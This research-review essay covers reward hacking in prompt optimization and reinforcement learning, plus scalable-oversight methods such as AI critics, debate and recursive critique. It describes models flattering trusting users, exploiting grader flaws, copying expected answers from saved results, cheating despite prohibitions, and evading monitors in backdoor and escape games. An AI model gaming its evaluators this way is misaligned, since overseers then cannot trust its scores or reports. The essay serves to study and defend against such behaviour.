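A matched experiment would start with one model, one task and an evaluator with a known flaw. Researchers would separately vary whether the optimizer receives a critique along with the score and whether it changes a prompt or the model's weights. All four combinations would have the same number of evaluations, and a reliable measure of quality would stay hidden from the optimizer.

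The researchers could then count the evaluations before the exploit appears and test whether it carries over to new tasks. They could also correct the evaluator and measure the work needed to remove the exploit. To test oversight, they could give overseers who don't know about the flaw a fixed amount of time to find it. Agrawal and colleagues' comparison of GEPA with GRPO can't be used to answer these questions, because it changed both the feedback and the thing being optimized, and its tasks had reliable scores that left little to exploit.

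## Can an overseer read what was learned?

If a model has learned to exploit its evaluator, an overseer has to find the exploit before removing it. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll argue that this is much easier when the weights stay fixed, because any strategy the optimizer discovers then has to go into the prompt, where a person can read and delete it. They use the term *legible learning* for methods that store what was learned in human-readable form.

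The usual alternative is to read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. Some models answer without one, and a model doesn't need to write down a simple decision, such as whether to flatter a user. A model also writes a new chain of thought for each task, so nobody can read them all in advance and rule out a surprise on a rare input. An overseer who finds an exploit in a chain of thought can't directly edit it out of the model.

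### Three rewards with deliberate flaws

Biddulph and Carroll tested the idea in three environments, each with a reward that a model could exploit:

- **Hinted exam questions.** Half of a set of multiple-choice questions include a hint that suggests a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint where there is one and answering correctly otherwise.
- **Targeted sycophancy.** Simulated users ask about mistaken or speculative ideas. Notes on past conversations show that some users check the advice they get and others follow it uncritically. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users.
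- **Word chains.** The model links words through familiar phrases, as in ROCK, ROLL, DICE ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"), then criticizes its own chain. An AI grader reads the criticism and may reject a link because of it, so a model can score higher by insisting that its work is correct.

One study optimized prompts with GEPA, trained other models by reinforcement learning, and compared the two methods at similar rates of reward hacking. It checked whether the GEPA prompts described the exploit and whether the models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it in their chain of thought.

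In all three environments, prompts that led to frequent hacking described the exploit in a large majority of cases, while the trained models' reasoning mentioned it less consistently. The reasoning of models trained on the sycophancy reward sometimes expressed disbelief in the user's delusion, but it very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

The comparison favours prompts because Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning. Prompts would probably have a smaller advantage on programming tasks, where cheating usually takes planning that tends to show in the chain of thought.

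### The sycophancy prompt before and after

One optimized prompt for the sycophancy environment set out the whole scheme, with a sample answer for each type of user. The sceptical user, who fears that tiles are tracking him, reads that there is no scientific evidence for this. The trusting user reads that industrial surveillance is a documented reality and that signal-blocking pouches may help.

The prompt also had many rules about style, such as putting the first few words of most paragraphs in bold. Biddulph and Carroll developed a method that automatically removes parts that don't contribute to the reward. They then illustrated *prompt sanitization*, which means deleting the instructions that describe the exploit and keeping the rest:

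| Part of the shortened prompt | Before sanitization | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting users | Use the notes on past conversations to classify the user as a sceptic or a believer | Deleted |
| Answers to sceptics | Say that there is no scientific evidence, and cite psychology, stress and fatigue | Kept, and now applies to everyone |
| Answers to believers | Say that credible evidence supports the idea, and cite covert surveillance and quantum mechanics | Deleted |
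| Practical advice | Sound professional and fit the chosen version of reality, with therapy for sceptics and encryption for believers | Sound professional, for example by suggesting therapy |

In the experiments, sanitization generally reduced the hacking rate and the proxy reward and raised the true reward, which measures the behaviour they wanted. The prompts therefore contained useful lessons as well as exploits, and the useful lessons remained after the edit. The experiments didn't combine shortening with sanitization, so they didn't test the exact text in the table. A language model did the sanitizing, but each optimization run produces only one prompt, so a person could do it too.

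The advice to seek therapy matches a criterion in the reward for sceptical users that answers suggest talking to a human. A developer could therefore use an optimized prompt to find out what an environment rewards, and fix any flaws before training a model's weights in it. In the word-chain environment, the fix would be to remove the model's commentary before the grader reads its answer.

### Describing what another model learned

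The optimized prompts are readable, but in two of the three environments none earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words, and that GEPA's few large edits may miss what many small weight updates can find. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Meets Reinforcement Learning for Global and Local Interpretability*, describe a similar trade-off in classifying complex text, where readable prompts perform worse than fine-tuning and scale less well.

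To narrow the gap, Biddulph and Carroll trained a *teacher* model by reinforcement learning on the same task. They then showed GEPA examples of the teacher's work, so the optimizer could look for what the teacher did differently and write it into the prompt. This improved GEPA's results even without the teacher's chain of thought, so it might also work with a teacher whose reasoning is missing or unreadable. It also offers a way to interpret an existing model by turning some of its strategies into text.

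Such a description may be incomplete, and an overseer can't tell whether the missing part is a harmless skill or another exploit. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) studied training examples that give no visible sign of what a model learns from them. They instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. Training another copy of the model on such numbers can transmit the preference, although the animal never appears in the data.

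Hu and colleagues then searched for a system prompt that would make the original model likely to produce the same numbers. In theory, the best prompt is the one that generated the data. They had GPT-5.4-mini propose prompts and showed it each prompt's score and some of the data, but it did not name the animal in any of 20 runs. One of its prompts described "a strict numeric puzzle solver", which matches how the examples look to a reader.

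The paper's own method, SALVE, identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs. It starts with a *soft prompt*, a block of numbers that replaces the system prompt's words and that training can adjust gradually. SALVE then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt in words, and builds the text one sentence at a time, keeping the sentences that best predict the data. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not.

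The sycophancy environment was much easier to describe because a reader can see the pattern by comparing a few conversations. Teacher guidance probably works best for strategies that can be spotted this way. Not every kind of prompt search guarantees readable text. Hu and colleagues got strings such as "fungal NK Willow school" from methods that swap individual word pieces to improve the score. GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes them.

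### Behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention

An optimized prompt doesn't need to spell out a habit the model already has. In an early version of the word-chain environment, the user asked for a ruthlessly critical assessment, but the model often wrote no self-criticism even before optimization, so the optimized prompt didn't need an instruction to hide flaws. To measure whether the reward encouraged concealment, Biddulph and Carroll had to change the request to ask for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid.

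Agents can cheat even when nothing in the prompt tells them to, so an overseer has to inspect what they do as well as the prompt. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle and two other puzzles in which they could cheat, and the models sometimes did so even when the prompt explicitly prohibited it. Agents in Wahi's early benchmark runs listed the files in their workspace, opened saved results from earlier evaluations and copied out the expected answer.

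Sanitization can also leave behind text that causes hacking indirectly. A rule about tone in the full sycophancy prompt recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance". Biddulph and Carroll found that an instruction like this, though it looks stylistic, tends to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. In the exam environment, some hints were fake scripts that appeared to grade the answer. Describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. In such cases, hacking still fell after sanitization but didn't stop.

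A prompt can also contain instructions that have no effect. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared an AI agent's conversations with its instructions in a trial where it helped people reflect on their goals. The agent followed rules that could be checked from its output, such as getting the participant to settle on a single goal. None of the rules about manner changed its behaviour; for example, it challenged participants equally often whether or not it was instructed to. Someone who read the prompt with that instruction would have expected the agent to challenge participants more than it did.

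### Long prompts and harmless-looking rules

Optimized prompts can become too long to inspect easily. In Singhal and colleagues' tests, TextGrad's prompts grew to an average of 14.7 times their original length, while PrefPO's grew to 2.2 times when it was told to make minimal changes. On other tasks, up to 34% of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetitive.

Sixteen researchers and engineers rated a small sample of prompts for readability, quality of specification and ease of maintenance. PrefPO's prompts averaged 3.5 out of 6 and TextGrad's 2.6. The raters agreed poorly with one another, and all of them worked at the company that developed PrefPO, so the ratings are weak evidence. The measurements of length and repetition don't depend on the raters' judgment.

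How much GEPA lengthens a prompt varies with the task. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that GEPA's final prompts for scientific reasoning were only about twice as long as the initial ones, and much of the new text was advice on method, such as when to use a particular theorem about polynomials. The Terminal-Bench prompt that grew from 5 lines to 195 is less reassuring because, according to *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, its lessons included exact file paths and phrases that the automatic checker looked for in a program's output. An auditor who knew how the checker worked could recognize these as preparation for a particular test.

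Without that knowledge, an exploit can look like ordinary good advice. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) audited optimized prompts and other instruction files from twelve benchmarks. An AI agent reviewed each instruction and flagged any that might explain a large gain, and the researchers checked each flagged instruction by hand. They then added the instruction most likely to explain the gain to the original prompt and measured its effect with three models.

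That one sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain, usually by exploiting a flaw in the grading. On a spreadsheet benchmark, for example, the rule was to enter computed values instead of formulas. The grader was treating every formula as an empty cell, though the rule sounds like a reasonable preference. GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 35% to 74% with the full set of optimized instructions, and to 75% with the single rule alone. After the researchers fixed the grader, the original prompt scored 69% and the optimized instructions 75%.

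Across the benchmarks with repairable flaws, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. This also affects how to interpret GEPA's largest lead over GRPO, which came on HotpotQA. When Zeng and colleagues used GEPA's published HotpotQA prompt with GPT-5.4 nano, it gained 23 points under the usual grading, which requires an exact match with the reference answer. A sentence asking for the shortest possible answer gained 18 points. When the researchers graded answers by meaning, GEPA's prompt gained 6 points, which they attribute to better document retrieval. Some of GEPA's original lead may therefore have come from formatting, though Zeng and colleagues used a different model from Agrawal and colleagues, so the proportions may not carry over.

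The improvement in mathematics described in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* has a similar explanation. An audit of individual answers found no case where GEPA's prompt corrected demonstrably wrong reasoning. Both findings support the case for readable prompts because the researchers could identify the rule responsible, but they also had to examine the grader and run the rule separately.

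### The record, the rule and the reason

An auditor may want a record of who said what, for instance to find every change that followed from one physician's mistaken comment. She may want a readable statement of the rule the model now follows. Or she may want a true account of why its behaviour changed. These can come apart, and none of the usual products of training provides all of them:

| | Record of who said what | Readable statement of the rule | True account of why behaviour changed |
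|---|---|---|---|
| Critique log | Yes, if it identifies each critic | No, only what the critics asked for | No |
| Optimized prompt | No, unless the developer also saves the feedback behind each edit | Yes, for instructions the optimizer added | Only with tests of which instructions matter |
| Reward model | Only in its training data, if the developer saves it | No, it outputs a number | No |

A critique log is the best record of what was learned, but the model may have ignored a comment or drawn the wrong lesson from it. An optimized prompt merges lessons from many comments and usually doesn't show which comments they came from. Developers could keep a history of edits, but in a study that Singhal and colleagues cite, practitioners left 78% of their prompt changes undocumented.

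The prompt is more useful than the success rate for finding the rule that agents learned. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), some GEPA prompts taught agents to predict from visible features of a task, so they could succeed without using the channel meant for requesting information. An overseer who saw only the success rate could have assumed that the agents were using the channel as intended.

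Even a clearly stated rule can rest on a false claim, as the ban on "unknown" did. The optimizer may also keep an instruction that scored well by chance. On Terminal-Bench, Zeng and colleagues re-evaluated every version from 16 optimization runs, half of which used GEPA. The scores recorded during optimization had risen by 7 to 9 points, but careful retesting put the change between a gain of 0.4 points and a loss of 3.2. An overseer reading those prompts to learn why performance improved would have been trying to explain a gain that retesting didn't support.

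A reward model is the least readable of the three. An auditor can score chosen examples and look for patterns, such as higher rewards for longer answers, but the model contains no written statement of its standard. *IR³* (2026) tries to recover one indirectly by inferring a reward from the behaviour of a model trained with RLHF. It then separates out the part of that reward that encourages exploits and retrains the model with that part removed or penalized. The recovered reward is an inference and may be wrong.

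Developers can sometimes delete a learned exploit from a model's weights, as they can from a prompt. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a method that adds a removable set of weights to a model and uses a monitor to confine what the model learns about exploiting its reward to those weights. With these weights removed, the model exploited its reward less than with any other method tested and still did better on the intended task than before training. However, the method needs a monitor that catches some of the exploits, and developers can't read the removed weights to find out what they did.

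### Deleting one instruction at a time

An overseer can find out which parts of a prompt matter by removing them and measuring the effect. A practical audit could have five steps:

1. Divide the prompt into single instructions. *AISPA* (2026), a guide to auditing system prompts, uses spans of text that each express one instruction, usually a sentence.
2. Flag instructions that mention the grader, depend on who the user is, or require an oddly specific format or phrase.
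3. Delete one instruction and run both versions of the prompt on the same new tasks. Record the score the optimizer used and a separate measure of quality.
4. Add each important instruction on its own to the original prompt, as Zeng and colleagues did.
5. Remove all the suspected exploits together and test the result again.

If deleting an instruction lowers the optimizer's score but not the separate measure, the instruction is probably an exploit. If both fall, it was useful. If neither changes, it may be clutter, or another instruction may have the same effect. In the sycophancy prompt, for example, the jargon might keep the model agreeing with trusting users after the explicit rule is deleted, which is why step 5 is necessary.

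Testing an instruction alone can also underestimate its effect. On a benchmark of research-level mathematics, one of Zeng and colleagues' rules recovered at most about half of the gain from the optimized instructions, which made the same point more persuasively by including a reason and a reminder just before the final answer.

The tasks should be new because a prompt can overfit the tasks used to develop it. Wahi tuned a judge's prompt until the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 software directories, but agreement was only 52% on the full set of 54 repositories.

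Random variation between runs determines how much testing the audit needs. If repeated evaluations of the same prompt have a standard deviation of σ points, the number of evaluations each version needs to have an 80% chance of revealing a true difference of Δ points is about

N = 2 × (2.8 / Δ)² × σ²

Zeng and colleagues found a typical σ of about 4 points on Terminal-Bench. An instruction worth 20 points would show up in a single evaluation of each version, but one worth 3.4 points would take 22 evaluations of each. Testing every line of a 195-line prompt that thoroughly would take about 4,300 evaluations of the whole benchmark. At the usual 5% significance level, about ten lines with no effect would appear to matter by chance. It makes more sense to start with the flagged instructions and with whole sections, then divide any section with a large effect.

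Such an audit is a good use of a busy expert's time. A physician could read one prompt in an afternoon, and software could run most of the tests. A layperson could spot a rule that treats trusting patients differently, but she might not notice that a plausible rule about drug doses is wrong. She would also need someone else to supply the separate measure of quality in step 3.

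## Who checks the critic when nobody can score the result

The methods where criticism worked best used an answer key, program tests or a simulator to decide what to keep. Someone overseeing a more capable system may have none of these.

Researchers have tried to replace the answer key with AI-assisted human judges, debates between models, critiques of critiques, and checks of individual claims. They mostly test these methods on tasks with known answers, which they hide from the judge.

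### Human judges with AI critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained an OpenAI model to criticize summaries. They asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary, either without help or with eight of the model's critiques. People with the critiques listed about 50% more flaws, although the largest increase was in minor ones.

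A longer list could simply mean that people accepted bad suggestions. The researchers therefore had some writers hide a flaw in a summary and record what it was. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers considered 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted reviewers', so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

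Saunders and colleagues also found that models could often recognize a poor answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it, and saw no sign that this gap shrank in larger models. So when a critic finds no flaws, that is only weak evidence that the answer is sound.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied RLHF to the critic itself. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then ranked critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. For code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but they still caught fewer bugs than the model.

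CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques tended to include more of them. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by filtering.

The inserted bugs served as an answer key. When contractors ranked critiques of unaltered code, they agreed less with one another, and critics trained on those rankings performed worse. A physician, though not a layperson, could similarly plant errors in a few hundred medical answers to train or test a critic. But she could plant only the kinds of error she had thought of.

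Newer AI critics can make useful comments on expert work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. They judged 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct. That rate is impressive, but an author who acted on all of these points would follow a mistaken one about once in every five or six. The AI conference AAAI-26 tried AI reviews on a large scale, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey drew 5,834 responses, but it measured opinions about accuracy and did not test whether the reviews were accurate.

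### Debate as a source of reward

A judge assisted by a critic still has to decide whether the critic is right. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which models argue before a judge. They hoped that an able opponent would expose a false claim that the judge would otherwise miss.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a version of debate with a proposer and a critic. A strong model, acting as proposer, answers a problem and argues for its answer. The same model, acting as critic, agrees or disagrees and gives its reasons. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The paper compares this with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears only the proposer.

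In some earlier experiments, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, so debate may have helped just by giving the judge evidence. Here the judge saw the whole problem and the answer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with automatic scoring that the judge couldn't use. The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

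The last column of the table covers only correct verdicts and shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarizing what it had heard.

| Task | Strong model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from adding the critic, in points | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
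| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points. The two smallest differences could easily be chance.

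In the three pairs where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected about as many right answers as before. Approving fewer wrong answers is the more valuable improvement for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than simply accept them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. The researchers recommend testing for both before relying on debate. But finding out whether the critic is better than the judge requires known answers, so a developer would have to run that test on similar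 tasks that have them and hope the result also holds where the answers are unknown.

In the successful pairs, debate brought the judge's score to within 3 points of the critic's own, but the judge corrected few of the critic's mistakes. Almost all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A single critique would therefore have worked nearly as well as a debate and taken less compute.

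Further rounds may matter more in training, when the policy learns to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training a model on an AI judge's verdicts. With a weakened judge, letting the proposer answer the critic made the verdicts more reliable, and the trained model became nearly as accurate as one trained with a stronger judge and no reply. The judge's reliability still declined during training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an experiment by Wells et al. in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

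The best format may depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger groups of judges. The comparison used only one pair of models, and a consensus would presumably mislead a weak judge if both models shared the same error. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that human judges may also benefit more from debate than weak AI judges do. If so, experiments with AI judges underestimate how much debate could help people.

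### Critiques of critiques

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose that checking a critique is easier still, because the critique has already picked out the steps that matter. An overseer who can't evaluate an answer might then be able to evaluate a critique of it, or a critique of that critique.

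Thirty-two graduates worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some answered a question directly. Others saw two people's answers, criticized them and gave their own, and others did so after seeing two answers and two critiques. On high school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% and then 91% over these three stages. It reached 94% at a fourth stage, where participants also saw two critiques of the critiques.

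People at the later stages had more of other people's work to draw on, so the researchers also compared methods that took about the same total effort:

| Method | Average accuracy over the five sets |
|---|---|
| One person's answer | 64% |
| Majority vote over five answers | 76% |
| Majority vote over critiques | 79% |
| Critique of critiques | 80% |

A simple vote could have produced almost three quarters of the improvement over a single answer. The advantage over voting on critiques was 1.6 points, or about one question in 64.

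The researchers then had people oversee a model that outperformed them. On harder mathematics questions, people alone scored 44% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 63%. People who criticized the model's answers reached 69%, and those who judged its critiques of its own answers reached 70%. Adding another level of critique lowered the score to 66%. This is promising because the human judges beat the stronger model without an answer key. But the researchers had removed every question the model always got wrong, which are the kind an overseer most needs help with.

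Critiquing critiques was no easier for AI critics than critiquing answers. Qwen2.5-14B gave the correct answer 98% of the time when shown two correct answers, 56% when one of the two was wrong, and 1% when both were wrong. Its critiques of critiques followed the same pattern, so adding more levels of critique can't correct an answer if every critic accepts the mistake it was given.

### Checking one claim at a time

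A judge who can't evaluate a whole critique may still be able to check part of it. Suppose an AI agent reports that its program passed every test, and a critic objects that the agent never ran them. The judge can check this in the agent's log, even without understanding the program.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train agents using critiques that are themselves checked. A monitor reads the full record of an agent's actions and writes a critique of any deception. A separate verifier, which doesn't change during training, checks the critique against the record. The agent loses reward if the record supports the accusation. The monitor's reward is c for exposing real deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for anything else, such as a false accusation.

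They prove that, under certain conditions, the monitor's best strategy is to report accurately and the agent's is to avoid deception. The penalty must outweigh what the agent could gain by deceiving, and the verifier's average error on any critique must stay below c/2. For example, let c = 1 and suppose the agent was honest. An accurate report should score 0 and a false accusation −1. If the verifier scores the report 0.4 too low and the accusation 0.4 too high, the scores are −0.4 and −0.6, so the monitor still does better by reporting accurately. With errors of 0.6, the scores are −0.6 and −0.4, and the monitor does better by making the false accusation.

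The method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in role-playing tasks, using models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The gains persisted when a notably weaker monitor supervised the agent. This is some of the best evidence that a weak critic can be useful when the task has no answer key, although the models were small.

The proof covers the verifier's worst error on any possible record and critique, and nobody can measure that error for free-form text. The scoring rule also penalizes a monitor that misses deception, so the verifier would have to notice deception that the critique doesn't mention. An agent's log can only settle questions about what the agent did, so it can't show whether a proposed drug trial is too small to detect a dangerous side effect.

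Scientific peer review has the same limitation. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) sorts ten common criteria by how well a reviewer can establish the truth before the decision. Only the completeness of reporting is relatively easy to check. Evidence on technical correctness is limited, and there is no reliable way to establish a paper's novelty or importance at that point. Checking individual claims could free reviewers from routine work, but they would still have to make these larger judgements.

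### Judges who trust the model too much

All of these methods that involve people depend on how those people use the help they receive. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. In the first study, 192 people answered after questioning an AI model that was right 75% of the time. They were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's answer.

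Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference overall, but it helped when the model was wrong.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They read the model's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They scored 74%, or 73% if they also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. Ten people who did the research without AI help also scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

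Participants were more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A participant who verified one true statement in a wrong answer may have taken it as support for the whole answer.

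They also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which participants had outperformed an AI assistant. On the specialist exam questions, people who had longer conversations with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have succeeded largely by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the assistant on the rest. That strategy stops working once the assistant can correctly answer every question the person can.

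How an AI model's help is presented seems to affect how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts relied too much on a model when they saw its verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence. Showing them two outputs with opposite verdicts seemed to reduce this overreliance. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people with more favourable attitudes to AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected, and that paying for good performance didn't improve accuracy. It may therefore help to have judges record their own view before seeing the model's, and then show them the best case on each side.

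### Oversight across a wider gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimate how quickly oversight fails as the overseer falls further behind the model it oversees in ability in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had models play four games in which one player tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to stop the first. They measured the models' general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about 10 games for each one it loses.

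They then estimated the overseer's chance of success against a model rated 400 points higher:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through conversation | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Detect a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

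Debate looks much safer than the other games partly because a judge who flipped a coin would succeed half the time, while a random player would almost never win the others. The chances of success generally fall further as the gap widens.

The estimates already assume the best number of intermediate overseers. A trusted model could supervise a slightly stronger one, which would then supervise the next. This can narrow the gap between each overseer and the model it supervises, but every step has to succeed. Four steps that each succeed 85% of the time would all succeed only 52% of the time.

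These are rough projections from simple games where the researchers told models to act as opponents. A critic's job is easier when the model isn't working against it. Some details are also more encouraging than the totals. More capable models did better at the backdoor game because their code worked more often, not because they hid the backdoors better. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage. But Recchia and colleagues caution that the questions didn't get harder, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

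### Choosing between human and AI critics

| | Human critic | AI critic |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $23 for each program that Chen and colleagues' annotators criticized and repaired | Mainly the computing needed to run the model, once somebody has trained it |
| Speed | About 50 minutes per critique for OpenAI's contractors | Fast enough to review papers for a large conference |
| Shared blind spots | Two reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 3.4% of the time | Two AI reviewers did so 20.9% of the time |
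| Accountability | Can answer for a decision, if able to check the work | A developer can log and test its critiques, but a person or organization has to take responsibility |

Both overlap figures come from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. Overlap isn't always bad, because two reviewers may have found the same real flaw. But shared blind spots would make extra critics much less useful. Suppose each of three critics misses a serious error half the time. All three miss it 12.5% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 50% of the time if they always miss the same errors.

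A human and an AI reviewer's criticisms overlapped only 5.1% of the time, so pairing them yields almost as many different criticisms as pairing two people. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticized, but made only 46% of that panel's specific criticisms. An overseer who already has several AI critics would probably gain more from adding a person than another model.

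*READY or Not* (2026) warns, however, that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers can't perform the check. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the power of any single critic instead. Under their proposal for peer review, the person who writes a critique shouldn't decide the outcome alone, and somebody else should check the critique before it influences the decision. The people affected should be able to challenge it, and poorly supported reviews that swayed a decision should stay on record. A developer could apply the same rules to a critique before an editor acts on it. Wang and colleagues argue for these principles but don't test them.

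### What to criticize in a 27-hour task

The evaluator METR reported in November 2026, in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", that public models can complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. A reviewer with an hour for such a task can't follow everything the model did, so it matters which parts she checks.

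A plan is short, and criticizing it early can prevent many hours of wasted work. The user may notice that the plan has the wrong goal or leaves out a constraint, even if she couldn't carry out the work herself. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) evaluates an AI system for social science research in which a person could refuse to approve a study because of a design flaw. The evaluation counts such a refusal as a success, because the system is meant to prevent unreliable claims from being published. A critic can therefore be useful by stopping bad work without knowing how to fix it. But the model may not follow a plan after it has been approved.

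Reviewing a random sample of a model's intermediate steps is more likely to reveal a bad habit than an isolated mistake. Suppose a task takes 500 steps and the reviewer checks 25 of them. If only one step is wrong, she has a 5% chance of seeing it. If the model cuts corners in a tenth of the steps, she has about a 93% chance of seeing at least one example. Software that compares the model's claims with its log could improve her chances of catching rare errors by directing her to suspicious steps.

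Criticizing a general rule can affect thousands of later tasks, so a physician may achieve more by correcting a medical model's instructions about urgent care than by reviewing ten answers. But a mistaken correction would spread just as widely, so she would still need to check some of the resulting answers.

### Where criticism can steer models now

Criticism can already guide work that software can test, such as many programs and some mathematics, and work where the user is the authority on what she wants, such as a letter or a summary for her own use. If experts can judge the work but have little time, their occasional critiques can train a cheaper grader, although Ye and Benton used AI models in place of the experts. Checking agents' reports against their logs is a plausible addition, but the evidence so far comes from small models.

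No comparable evidence yet shows that a layperson can correct errors in medical advice from a model with more medical knowledge than she has. Such evidence is also lacking for research whose value will become clear only years later, and for work by a model that is trying to mislead its overseer.

In a stronger test, laypeople would criticize a medical model, and the researchers would have no answer key for training the critics, filtering critiques, choosing revisions or deciding when to stop. Physicians would plant some errors that the AI critics tend to miss, and would grade the results only at the end. The accepted answers would have to be better than both those the model produced alone with the same amount of computation and those it produced by criticizing itself. If that advantage persisted with harder questions and more capable models, it would be good evidence for adding medical advice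 to the list.
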